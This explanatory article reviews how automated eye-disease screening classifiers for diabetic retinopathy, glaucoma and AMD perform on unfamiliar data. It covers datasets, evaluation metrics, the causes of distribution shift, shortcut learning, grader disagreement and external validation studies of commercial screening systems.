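# Eye-disease screening models on unfamiliar data: why they fail and how evidential uncertainty can flag it

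## Screening images, classifiers and how they are tested

Eye-disease screening looks for disease in people who have not yet noticed a problem with their sight. A camera operator photographs the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a trained reader decides whether the patient should see a specialist. Over the past decade, research groups and companies have trained image classifiers to read these photographs, and several of the resulting products have regulatory clearance in the United States. The classifiers often do well on images from the clinics that supplied their training data and worse on images from elsewhere. One proposed safeguard is evidential uncertainty, in which the classifier also outputs a measure of how little evidence supports its answer, so that a person can check the images with uncertain answers.

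Screening is worthwhile because treatment works best early. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* notes that proper treatment of diabetic retinopathy lowers the incidence of severe visual loss if doctors find the disease in time. Several countries run population-wide screening programmes. In glaucoma, treatment can halt or slow the damage but cannot repair it. Photographs can also be read remotely. In the American programme EyePACS, for example, primary care clinics take three views of each eye and send them to a reader elsewhere, according to *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*.

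### What the images show

Screening usually uses a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye. It takes a minute or two per eye, often without drops to widen the pupil, and typically covers a field of 30 to 50 degrees, according to *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025). The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, appears as a large pale spot with blood vessels running out from it. The macula, a darker area to one side of the disc, provides detailed central vision.

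A photograph gives little idea of depth. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans the retina and shows its layers in cross-section. The device takes many parallel slices, which together form a three-dimensional volume.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retinal vessels from high blood sugar. The first visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny red dots where a vessel wall bulges. Haemorrhages and yellowish deposits called exudates follow, and in the most advanced stage fragile new vessels grow and bleed. Graders commonly rate severity as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative), and "referable" disease usually starts at grade 2. On OCT, the disease appears as swelling and dark pockets of fluid. Swelling of the macula is called diabetic macular oedema.

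Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. The hollow at the centre of the optic disc, called the cup, widens as nerve fibres die, so readers compare the cup's height with the disc's. They also look for small haemorrhages at the disc and for gaps in the layer of nerve fibres around it. OCT measures the thickness of that layer directly. *GAMMA Challenge* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that relying on only one of the two image types would miss about 46% of glaucoma cases.

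Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages central vision in older people. Its early sign in a fundus photograph is drusen, yellow deposits beneath the retina that look like small bumps on OCT. Later, retinal tissue may waste away, or new vessels may grow under the retina and leak. Polypoidal choroidal vasculopathy (PCV), a subtype of AMD especially common in Asian patients, has polyp-like swellings of the vessels.

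### From photograph to decision

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compares screening models using a typical set-up for classifying fundus photographs. Software first finds the bright circle of the retina, crops away the rest, pads the result to a square and shrinks it to 392 by 392 pixels. A neural network, pretrained on many other images, then turns the pixels into a list of numbers that summarise the picture. A final layer combines those numbers into two raw scores, one for "no referable disease" and one for "referable disease".

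Softmax, the standard last step, turns the raw scores into probabilities. For a raw score *z* for each class *k*, the probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a patient's scores are 0.4 for no disease and 1.6 for disease. Their exponentials are about 1.49 and 4.95, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77. A clinic that refers every patient whose disease probability exceeds 0.5 would refer this patient, but would not if its threshold were 0.8.

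Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also sum to one whatever the image is. Even a photograph of a hand would get probabilities for "disease" and "no disease", and one might be much higher than the other.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The basic measures of a screening model come from comparing its decisions with a reference diagnosis. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 eyes have referable disease.

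| | Model refers | Model does not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model refers, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it does not refer, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Overall accuracy is 89.5%, but a model that never referred anybody would reach 90%.

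The F1 score ignores the healthy eyes that the model correctly left alone. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of referrals that turn out to be right (85 of 175, or 49%), by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 85}{2 \times 85 + 90 + 15} = 0.62$$

F1 depends on how common the disease is. With 40 diseased eyes per 1,000 instead of 100, and the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would fall to 0.40. When a model sorts images into several diseases, researchers compute F1 for each disease and average the scores. A macro-average weights all diseases equally, while a weighted average gives common diseases more weight, so it can hide failure on rare ones.

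Sensitivity, specificity and F1 change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A model can rank eyes well and still give misleading probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose the model in the example above was on average 99% confident on 700 eyes and right on 665 (95%), and on average 85% confident on the other 300 and right on 230 (about 77%). The gaps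 are 0.04 and 0.083, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.083, or about 0.05. The error can be much larger in practice: one AMD model that Jebeli and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.911 and an ECE of 0.257.

### Where the images come from

Most published work on these models uses a small number of public datasets, six of which recur in the research on unfamiliar data. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the AIROGS dataset, and *OLIVES Dataset* (Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced OLIVES.

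| Dataset | Target disease | Size | Origin | Camera or scanner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS (Kaggle release) | Diabetic retinopathy | 88,702 fundus photographs | United States | Several makes, including Canon, Topcon, Optovue and Centervue | Conquer and colleagues |
| APTOS 2019 | Diabetic retinopathy | 3,662 labelled fundus photographs | India | Not reported | Jebeli and colleagues; Conquer and colleagues |
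| Messidor-2 | Diabetic retinopathy | 1,748 fundus photographs | France | Topcon TRC NW6 | Jebeli and colleagues; Conquer and colleagues |
| AIROGS | Glaucoma | 112,732 fundus photographs from 60,071 patients | United States, 500 sites | At least nine models; unknown for 21% of images | de Vente and colleagues |
| GAMMA | Glaucoma | 300 pairs of fundus photograph and OCT volume from 276 patients | Guangzhou, China | Kowa and Topcon cameras; Topcon Triton OCT | Wu and colleagues |
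| OLIVES | Diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema | 1,268 near-infrared fundus images and 78,189 OCT slices from 96 eyes | Houston, United States | Heidelberg Spectralis | Prabhushankar and colleagues |

Each dataset has limitations. EyePACS is large and close to daily practice, but only one clinician graded each image. *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* repeats an estimate that a quarter of the images are too blurred or badly exposed to grade. Technicians from the Aravind Eye Hospital travelled to rural areas to take the APTOS images, according to a dataset description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. One clinician graded each of these images too. The Messidor-2 images were all taken with one camera model and come without disease grades, so users must add grades from another source.

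AIROGS has the most careful glaucoma labels of the group, with two graders per eye and a specialist to settle disagreements. However, those graders ignored other diseases, and the organisers removed every ungradable image from the public training set. In GAMMA, the comparison eyes came from a group of short-sighted patients whose average age was 36, much younger than the people a glaucoma programme would mostly screen. OLIVES follows 87 patients through two clinical trials, so it has many images of few people, and none of the eyes is healthy. Its fundus images are near-infrared, while those in the other five sets are colour photographs.

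Some research groups also use in-house sets from their own clinic. *Confidence-aware multi-modality learning for eye disease screening* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical one, with about 600 pairs of fundus and OCT images from 327 patients at an eye centre in Shantou, China, all taken with one Topcon device. A clinic has far more information about its own patients than public datasets provide about theirs. But this set contains only AMD and PCV, with no healthy eyes, and other groups cannot check results on it because it is private.

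Public eye images as a whole also represent the world's patients poorly. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 openly accessible sets with about 508,000 images, more than half of them from just three sets. Only one set came from sub-Saharan Africa. About 74% of the sets gave no information on patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even as totals, and only 15% stated which patients were eligible. *Publication of Datasets, a Step toward Advancing Data Science* reports that a 2023 recount listed 120 sets of colour fundus photographs alone. Despite the larger number, *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* still describes missing patient details, few diseases, and images more carefully selected than those in ordinary practice.

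### Internal and external tests

Developers test a model on images it was not trained on, because it could score well on its training images by memorizing them. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, they form an internal test set. An external test set comes from a hospital, camera or population that supplied no training images, so only an external test gives direct evidence of how the model will perform somewhere new.

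Internal and external tests are easy to confuse. In AIROGS, no patient appears in both the training and the test set, which rules out one common cause of inflated results. But the training images came from 486 of the 500 sites and the test images from 376, so at least 362 sites supplied both. The test is therefore internal, despite its size and variety. To get external results, de Vente and colleagues ran the same models on GAMMA and on REFUGE, an earlier public glaucoma set.

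Tests on pooled public data can be even more misleading. Researchers often merge several datasets, shuffle them and hold back a share for testing. The pooled data looks diverse, but every source in the test share has also supplied training images. In *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026) merged APTOS with two other sets and trained five models to recognise six diseases and healthy eyes. The best model reached a weighted F1 of 0.95 in cross-validation, which rotates the held-out share. They then audited their data and found that the width of the image file alone predicted the diabetic retinopathy label with 99.98% accuracy, because the label and the source dataset almost perfectly coincided. A model could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from. All five models had found every case of diabetic retinopathy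 in the test, which was perhaps an earlier sign of the problem.

The two researchers rebuilt the study from a single source and got a macro-averaged F1 of 0.686. The two F1 figures use different averages, so the gap between them does not measure the size of the error. Their AUC was higher on the external test set than on the internal one (0.978 against 0.930), so an external set may happen to be easier.

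### Unfamiliar images and uncertain answers

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one from a source or category that differs from the training data. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, such as one caused by a new camera or population. Whether an image is OOD depends on the model's training data, so a sharp, ordinary photograph from Guangzhou is in-distribution for a model trained on GAMMA but OOD for one trained only on images from Houston. Researchers also use the label for quite different things. Zou and colleagues count as OOD test samples images with artificial noise, pairs with one image missing, and images from a dataset the model was not trained on.

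The literature separates two kinds of uncertainty in a model's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image or the disease itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, haze in a photograph taken through a dense cataract can hide the edge of the optic cup, and training cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. It arises, for example, when a model trained only on diabetic retinopathy and healthy eyes is given a sharp photograph of a rare inherited retinal disease.

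Real cases can involve both kinds of uncertainty. A blurred photograph hides detail from any reader, and it is also unfamiliar to a model trained on the AIROGS public set, which has no ungradable images. Either kind may justify deferral, which means passing the image to a human reader instead of issuing the model's answer. The distinction still matters to a clinic because a second, clearer photograph may resolve uncertainty caused by hidden detail, whereas uncertainty caused by unfamiliarity will return with the next similar patient until somebody retrains the model.

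## What changes from one hospital to the next

A classifier learns how images and diagnoses go together at the hospitals that supplied its training data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) writes this relationship as

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$$

where *X* is the image and *Y* the diagnosis. *P(X)* describes which images turn up, and *P(Y|X)* how likely each diagnosis is for a given image. If a hospital buys a new camera, *P(X)* changes but any particular picture still means the same thing. This is covariate shift. Other differences between hospitals change *P(Y|X)* as well, so that even an identical photograph should get a different answer.

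*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts the differences by cause: the equipment, the patient population, how common the disease is, how it appears in the body, and how people label the images. In eye screening, these can change the images, the disease rate, the meaning of the label or which diseases patients might have. Most hospitals differ in several ways at once. In *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) trained a classifier on images from a programme in Singapore. Its AUC was 0.929 on images from the same programme and between 0.818 and 0.883 on three other datasets. The cameras, patients and graders could all have differed, so we can't tell from the drop alone which of them mattered.

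### Cameras and scanners

The clearest experiment on a change of device comes from *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). They built a system at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that reads an OCT scan and recommends how urgently a patient needs to be seen. One network labels each point in the scan as a type of tissue, fluid or artefact, and a second network turns the resulting map into a recommendation. The system got 5.5% of its recommendations wrong on 997 patients scanned with the same Topcon device type as the training patients.

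The team then ran the system on Heidelberg Spectralis scans of 116 patients, and 54 of its recommendations (46.6%) were wrong. The first network had labelled unfamiliar patterns in the scans as extra retinal layers. To correct this, the team hand-labelled slices from 152 other Spectralis scans and retrained only the first network, using scans from both devices. When they tested the system again, the number of wrong recommendations fell to 4 (3.4%). The patients and the second network were the same in both tests, so nearly all of the original failure must have come from the way tissue looks on Spectralis scans.

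The original system made fewer errors on a third device, a Zeiss Cirrus, where it was wrong on 16.4% of 61 scans. Retraining with six hand-labelled Cirrus scans brought this down to 9.8%, a difference of only four patients. De Fauw and colleagues also noticed a warning sign in the Spectralis experiment. They had trained five copies of the first network, and the five tissue maps differed widely on the unfamiliar scans.

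Retraining a model for each device takes work, and *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) still describes OCT models as harder to generalise than retinopathy screening models, partly because devices differ by vendor and clinics follow different scanning protocols.

Fundus cameras may matter less, at least for some products. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* tested VeriSee DR on 1,407 photographs from three camera models and compared the results with earlier ones from the software's original camera. Sensitivity on the three ranged from 89.4% to 95.7%, and specificity from 89.3% to 94.2%. The differences among the four cameras were not statistically significant. However, only 239 photographs showed referable disease, or about 80 per camera, so a six-point gap in sensitivity amounts to about five photographs.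 A test this small could easily miss a moderate drop in sensitivity. The software also rated every photograph gradable, which suggests the images were unusually clean.

Other results are less reassuring. In a comparison of cameras on 362 eyes, the EyeArt software detected 83% of proliferative disease in photographs from a camera with LED lighting, but only 33% in images from a camera that added a band of light to the colour picture.

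The most direct way to isolate the camera's effect is to photograph the same eye more than once. The AI-READI dataset includes repeated photographs of the same eye from a Topcon Triton, as well as photographs of it from two other devices, the Maestro2 and the Eidon. A 2026 evaluation of three retinopathy classifiers measured how well each one's answers agreed across pairs of these photographs. Pairs from the Triton alone give a baseline, since focus and framing vary even between two shots on one camera. Only disagreement beyond that baseline can be attributed to the change of device. The evaluation also examined eyes with scores close to the referral threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an eye that scores 0.51 on one camera and 0.49 on another gets opposite decisions, yet a change this small would hardly affect the AUC.

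### Field of view, pupil size and image quality

A model cannot detect a lesion that lies outside the photograph. *Evaluation of an AI System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019) tested this with images from a handheld camera, running one system on each patient's macula-centred images and then on those centred on the optic disc. The AUC for referable disease was 2.3% better on the macula-centred images. A clinic that changed its standard view could therefore lose some accuracy even with the same camera, patients and software.

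A model can also look worse than it is when clinicians examine more of the eye than its images show. In the EyeArt comparison, clinicians set the reference grade by examining the whole retina through a dilated pupil, while the software had only 45-degree photographs. When an eye had lesions in the periphery, the software was 80% less likely to grade it at least as high as the clinicians had. Some of those errors probably occurred because the photographs didn't show the lesions, rather than because the software misread the photographs.

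Drops that widen the pupil let in more light. Without them, photographs tend to be darker and to have shadows at the edges, particularly in older people, who often have smaller pupils. The effect on a finished product may be modest. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* split the test results of a MONA.health product by factors including camera, image quality and pupil dilation, and the AUC stayed above 0.95 in every group.

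Poor images can still lower sensitivity. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes a test of four commercial systems on the same images. When the researchers excluded images that human graders had called ungradable, sensitivity rose for all four systems, to between 91.2% and 96.6%. Image quality may not explain the whole rise, because excluding images also excludes patients, and people with cataracts or advanced disease are harder to photograph. Blurring or darkening good photographs by measured amounts would better isolate the effect of image quality.

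Software and people also disagree about which images are too poor to use. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR and RetCAD. IDx-DR rejected the images of 84 patients, RetCAD then rejected those of 21 more, and the human graders rejected another two. The published accuracy covers the 758 patients who remained, about 88% of the total. A clinic that rejected fewer images would give the same software harder ones.

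### Age, ancestry and retinal pigment

Healthy eyes differ between patients. The lens yellows and clouds with age, which dims the photograph and shifts its colours. The amount of pigment behind the retina varies with ancestry, so the background of a fundus photograph can be dark and even or pale enough to show the deeper vessels. A model trained mostly on one background may have learned to detect lesions by a contrast that is weaker on another.

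In the MONA.health results, sensitivity for retinopathy and macular oedema combined was 90.9% overall, but 82.5% in patients over 65 and 84.0% in white patients. The AUC was above 0.95 in both groups, so the model still ranked patients well, and the more likely problem is that a single referral threshold did not suit everybody. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of age or ancestry, because older patients may also have had cloudier images or milder disease, and the white patients may have been older. To isolate ancestry, researchers would have to compare patients matched for age, disease severity, image quality and camera.

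Hospitals often cannot tell whether their patients resemble those in the training data. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* tested Medios, an offline product, in Liberia. Its manufacturer said the training data contained more than 200,000 images, but the patients' ages, sexes and ethnicities were proprietary and not fully available to the researchers. Such gaps are common. *"Concerning trends" in AI eyecare*, from the Association of British Dispensing Opticians, describes a review of 36 eye-care tools with regulatory approval, in which only 52% of 131 clinical evaluations reported patients' ages.

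### Disease rate and severity

A change in how common the disease is can make a model's referrals much less reliable, even if the model works as well as before. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both a hospital clinic and a community screening programme, and each sees 1,000 people.

| | Hospital clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with disease | 30% | 5% |
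| Patients with disease | 300 | 50 |
| Correct referrals | 270 | 45 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 79% | 32% |

The model misses one diseased patient in ten at both sites. In the screening programme, though, there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber correct referrals by two to one. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and disease rate π, the share of referrals that are right, or precision, is

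$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The 2026 evaluation of three classifiers found a similar drop in practice. At the same threshold, one model's precision was 72% on patients from clinics and 33% on people from general population surveys. Its specificity was higher in the surveys (87% against 70%), and its AUC was almost the same (0.960 against 0.971). Precision fell because the disease was less common in the surveys, where the published figures imply a rate of about 6%, compared with about 43% in the clinics.

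The model's probabilities become misleading too. The example patient in the previous section had a disease probability of 0.77, or odds of 3.3 to 1. If that probability was right for a clinic where 30% of patients have disease, the equivalent at a 5% site comes from multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two sites' disease odds:

$$3.32 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.30/0.70} \approx 0.41$$

Odds of 0.41 to 1 equal a probability of 0.29, so a clinic that refers patients above 0.5 would no longer refer this one. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), simple corrections like this often work, but they assume nothing else has changed.

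A change in the mix of severity can explain a fall in AUC, but a change in disease rate alone cannot, because AUC only compares diseased eyes with healthy ones. Advanced retinopathy is easier to find than moderate retinopathy. In the test that ICEH describes, three of the four systems found all 93 proliferative cases and the other missed one. Suppose a model detects 99% of severe cases and 85% of moderate ones, wherever it is used. Its sensitivity would be 92% in a clinic where half of the referable cases are severe, but about 86% in a screening programme where only a tenth are.

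*RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models, uses the term "manifestation shift" when the physical signs of a disease differ between sites, and "population shift" when the anatomy differs for reasons unrelated to the disease. Later-stage retinopathy at one clinic would be an example of manifestation shift, and darker pigment an example of population shift.

### Grading rules and grader disagreement

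Most retinopathy labels are a grader's opinion of a photograph, and a model trained on them learns to imitate that person's grading. Castro and colleagues make a similar argument about radiologists' outlines of brain tumours. If the next hospital grades differently, some of the model's answers will be wrong there, even if the model and the images are the same.

Graders can differ widely on which images show disease. In the 2026 evaluation, five ophthalmologists each decided which of the same 766 clinic images showed referable disease. One chose 164 and another 267, so the apparent disease rate was 21% or 35% depending on the reader. The study of IDx-DR and RetCAD used graders in Poland and India and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 for the Polish graders and from 0.71 to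 0.78 for the Indian graders.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) examined why grades differ by comparing the majority grade of a group of ophthalmologists with the grade that retina specialists reached by discussion. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of the disagreements, and in 63 of these the specialists gave a grade one step higher. In another 39 cases, the two groups disagreed about whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, and the specialists usually lowered the grade. In 30 more, they disagreed about whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. This last distinction matters most for referral, because an eye with only microaneurysms has mild disease, while haemorrhages usually make it moderate.

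Some labels depend on more than the image. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* notes that OCT referral decisions may follow local pathways rather than image features alone. De Fauw and colleagues tried to avoid relying on individual opinion by determining the right referral from each patient's later records. Their eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with the scan, a fundus photograph and clinical notes.

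An apparent failure at a new site may be a labelling problem. To check, AIMLab at the Technion in Israel sends the images its model got wrong to a retinal specialist who does not know the original grades, as described in *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop for accurate diabetic retinopathy staging*.

### Diseases absent from training

A classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it. A retinopathy model may, by luck, refer a patient with an inherited retinal disease because some of the damage resembles retinopathy, or it may classify the eye as healthy. In an extreme case, Nandy and colleagues report that a standard retinopathy classifier confidently labeled images "referable" when they did not show a retina.

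Tests on selected data hide this weakness. De Fauw and colleagues criticise earlier OCT studies of AMD for using datasets that excluded other diseases, because real clinics also see patients with those diseases. Their own system covered more than 50 common diagnoses but still left out rare conditions.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label at the training site but has no necessary connection with the disease. Suppose a hospital's diabetes clinic uses a camera that leaves a small notch at the edge of each picture, and its general eye clinic uses one that doesn't. The notch appears in 90% of the diseased training images and 10% of the healthy ones. A model that relied only on the notch would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on an internal test set. It would refer every patient at a hospital where all the cameras leave a notch, and no patients at a hospital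 where none of them do.

Real models probably combine such cues with genuine signs of disease, so the damage would usually be smaller. Alutaibi and Alazmi's merged dataset had a similar cue, as the width of the image file almost perfectly predicted the label. Their audit showed that the cue was available but did not show that the models relied on it. A researcher could test this by changing the cue while leaving the retina untouched and checking whether the models' answers change.

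Medical care can also create shortcuts. Laser treatment for advanced retinopathy leaves scars, so a model might learn to recognise treated eyes and do worse on undiagnosed people, whom screening is meant to find. *What the Paper Doesn't Tell You*, a guide to reading ophthalmology research, advises readers to ask whether a model has learned to recognise the disease, the institution or the clinician's response.

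### What a single image can reveal

A warning score that a model computes from one photograph can detect only changes that affect that photograph.

| Change at the new hospital | Could one image show it? |
|---|---|
| Different camera or field of view, or poor quality | Often, because the picture itself looks different |
| Patients of a different age or ancestry | Sometimes, if their eyes look unlike those in the training data |
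| Different disease rate | No, because each image may look entirely ordinary |
| Different grading rule | No, because the image is the same and only its label differs |
| Disease absent from training | Sometimes, unless it resembles a familiar disease or a healthy eye |
| Shortcut that no longer tracks the disease | Often not, because the cue itself is familiar |

Shortcuts like the notch are very hard to spot because a healthy eye photographed with a notch looks like thousands of the training images, so the model will probably give a confident prediction.

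A hospital can detect a change in disease rate only by looking at many patients together. If a model starts giving high scores to 15% of patients instead of 8%, the disease may have become more common, but a new camera could also be raising everyone's scores. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* proposes a method for telling these apart, because a fix for one may not work for the other. To identify a change in grading, the hospital would also need new labels from its own graders. Castro and colleagues note that such labels are normally missing once a model is in use.

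## How screening models perform at new sites

When complete screening models were tested at new sites, some kept nearly all of their accuracy and others lost a lot of it. Many studies can't show whether accuracy fell, because they have no comparable result from the site where the model was trained.

### A well-known model rebuilt from public data

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a retinopathy model developed on 118,419 photographs from EyePACS and three Indian hospitals. Its AUC was 0.99 on both new EyePACS photographs and Messidor-2, the French dataset, which had supplied no training images. In *Reproduction study using public data* (2019), Voets, Møllersen and Bongo tried to get the same result with public images. They trained ten networks of the same type on the Kaggle release of EyePACS and averaged their predictions. The table compares the two models at their high-sensitivity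 settings.

| | Original, EyePACS | Original, Messidor-2 | Rebuilt, EyePACS | Rebuilt, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.853 |
| Sensitivity | 97.5% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | 93.4% | 93.9% | 84.7% | 71.2% |

The rebuilt model performed worse than the original even on images from its own source, so a change of site can't explain the whole gap between them. But the rebuilt model's AUC was 0.10 lower on Messidor-2 than on those images, while the original's AUC did not fall.

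Google's team suggested to Voets and colleagues that the most important reason for the lower performance was training on a single dataset, which can fit a model too closely to that dataset's cameras and patients. In the team's past experiments, this had changed the AUC by about 10%. The labels probably contributed too. The Messidor-2 grades that Voets and colleagues used describe the patient's worse eye. If only the left eye has disease, the photograph of the right eye also counts as diseased, and a model that correctly calls it healthy is marked wrong. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be an artefact of the grading. Voets and colleagues could not separate these causes, and they don't rule out having misread the original method.

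Their public training data was also small by commercial standards. They had 57,146 photographs for training and tuning, whereas *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a study of Indigenous Australians, describes a product trained on 2.3 million.

### Seven systems on American veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven commercial systems on 311,604 photographs from 23,724 veterans screened in Seattle and Atlanta. None of the companies had used these photographs in development. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, even mild, and patients whose photographs are ungradable. The researchers told the companies about this rule and the camera so that the companies could adjust their software.

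Measured against the original graders' decisions, the systems' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Specialists regraded 735 of the visits without seeing the earlier grades. Measured against the specialists' grades, the original graders had 82.2% sensitivity and 84.4% specificity. Only one system did about as well on both measures. Two others reached 92.7% sensitivity but had lower specificity than the graders. The most worrying result was that one system detected only 74.4% of proliferative disease, while the graders missed none of it in gradable photographs.

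The lowest sensitivities are partly due to the referral rule. Of the 8,465 visits that counted as positive, graders had called 3,861 ungradable. If a system read the photographs from one of those visits and correctly found no disease, that counted as a miss. A program that only checked image quality and flagged exactly those 3,861 visits would have had 46% sensitivity without detecting any retinopathy.

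The same rule affects the comparison between cities. Precision ranged from 42% to 63% in Seattle but only from 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Graders found retinopathy at similar shares of visits, 13.7% in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta. However, 16.2% of visits in Seattle were ungradable, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely widened patients' pupils with drops. Lee and colleagues suggest that disease was less common in Atlanta, but their rates of 14.8% for Atlanta and 30.0% for Seattle include ungradable visits.

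### Eight systems in an English screening programme

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far, of eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from 126,365 people. The images came from two years of the diabetic eye screening programme in North East London. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian patients, 32% by white patients and 17% by Black patients. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye, after up to three people had graded the images.

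In England, patients with mild retinopathy need a referral only if they also have signs of disease at the macula. But the systems flag any sign of retinopathy, as well as images they cannot assess, so many of the "false alarms" in the table are patients with real but mild disease. The sensitivities exclude visits that the human graders called ungradable.

| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False alarms among patients without referable disease |
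|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

All eight systems detected at least 95% of proliferative cases. Their results for referable disease as a whole varied more because about three-quarters of those cases were mild retinopathy with signs at the macula, which is harder to detect. Only Remidio met the programme's standards for human graders, which are sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80%. Those standards are harsh for software intended to decide which images a person should grade, because it can raise many false alarms and still save work. Depending on the system, between 26% and 77% of visits would have needed no human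 grading.

The researchers conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the first human graders on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease. But they compared how often the software flagged any retinopathy with how often the graders recommended referral, which is a stricter criterion. The first graders called 95.8% of proliferative cases referable but noticed some retinopathy in 98.4%, and only three of the eight systems exceeded the higher figure.

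Performance was similar across ethnic groups for the more severe grades, usually within two percentage points for any one system. It varied more for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi, for example, had 91.0% sensitivity in white patients and 83.9% in Black patients. Age made a larger difference for some products. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in patients under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 or over, and the earlier MONA.health results also showed lower sensitivity in older patients. The human graders also missed more cases in older patients, probably because the photographs were poorer.

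The London and veterans' studies measure how well products work at a new site, but not how much accuracy the products lost by moving there. The systems in London had much higher sensitivities than those in the veterans' study, but the London figures exclude ungradable visits and mild disease away from the macula. Those exclusions, rather than better software, could explain most of the difference.

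### Tests where accuracy held up

Other models besides Google's original have also done well on unfamiliar data. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a system by Ting and colleagues, tested on nearly 72,000 images from Singapore's national programme and ten multi-ethnic groups of patients. Its AUC for referable retinopathy was 0.936. In Thailand, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared a model with the graders in the national screening programme, using a panel of international retina specialists as the reference. Sensitivity was 97% for the model and 74% for the graders, and specificity was 96% and 98% respectively. All 25,326 images were gradable, so the comparison did not test how the model handles the ungradable photographs that clinics also produce.

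Duan and Tu (2025) also report very good external results in *Deep learning-based classification of multiple fundus diseases using ultra-widefield images*. Ultra-widefield cameras photograph about 200 degrees of the retina, several times the usual field. They trained a model to sort these images into 15 diseases and healthy eyes, using images from a hospital in Jiujiang, China. They tested it on 1,820 held-back images from the same hospital and 1,812 from another Chinese hospital. On the external images, the model's AUC was between 0.951 and 0.997 for each of the nine common diseases. For retinopathy it was 0.994, slightly higher than the 0.990 on the internal set.

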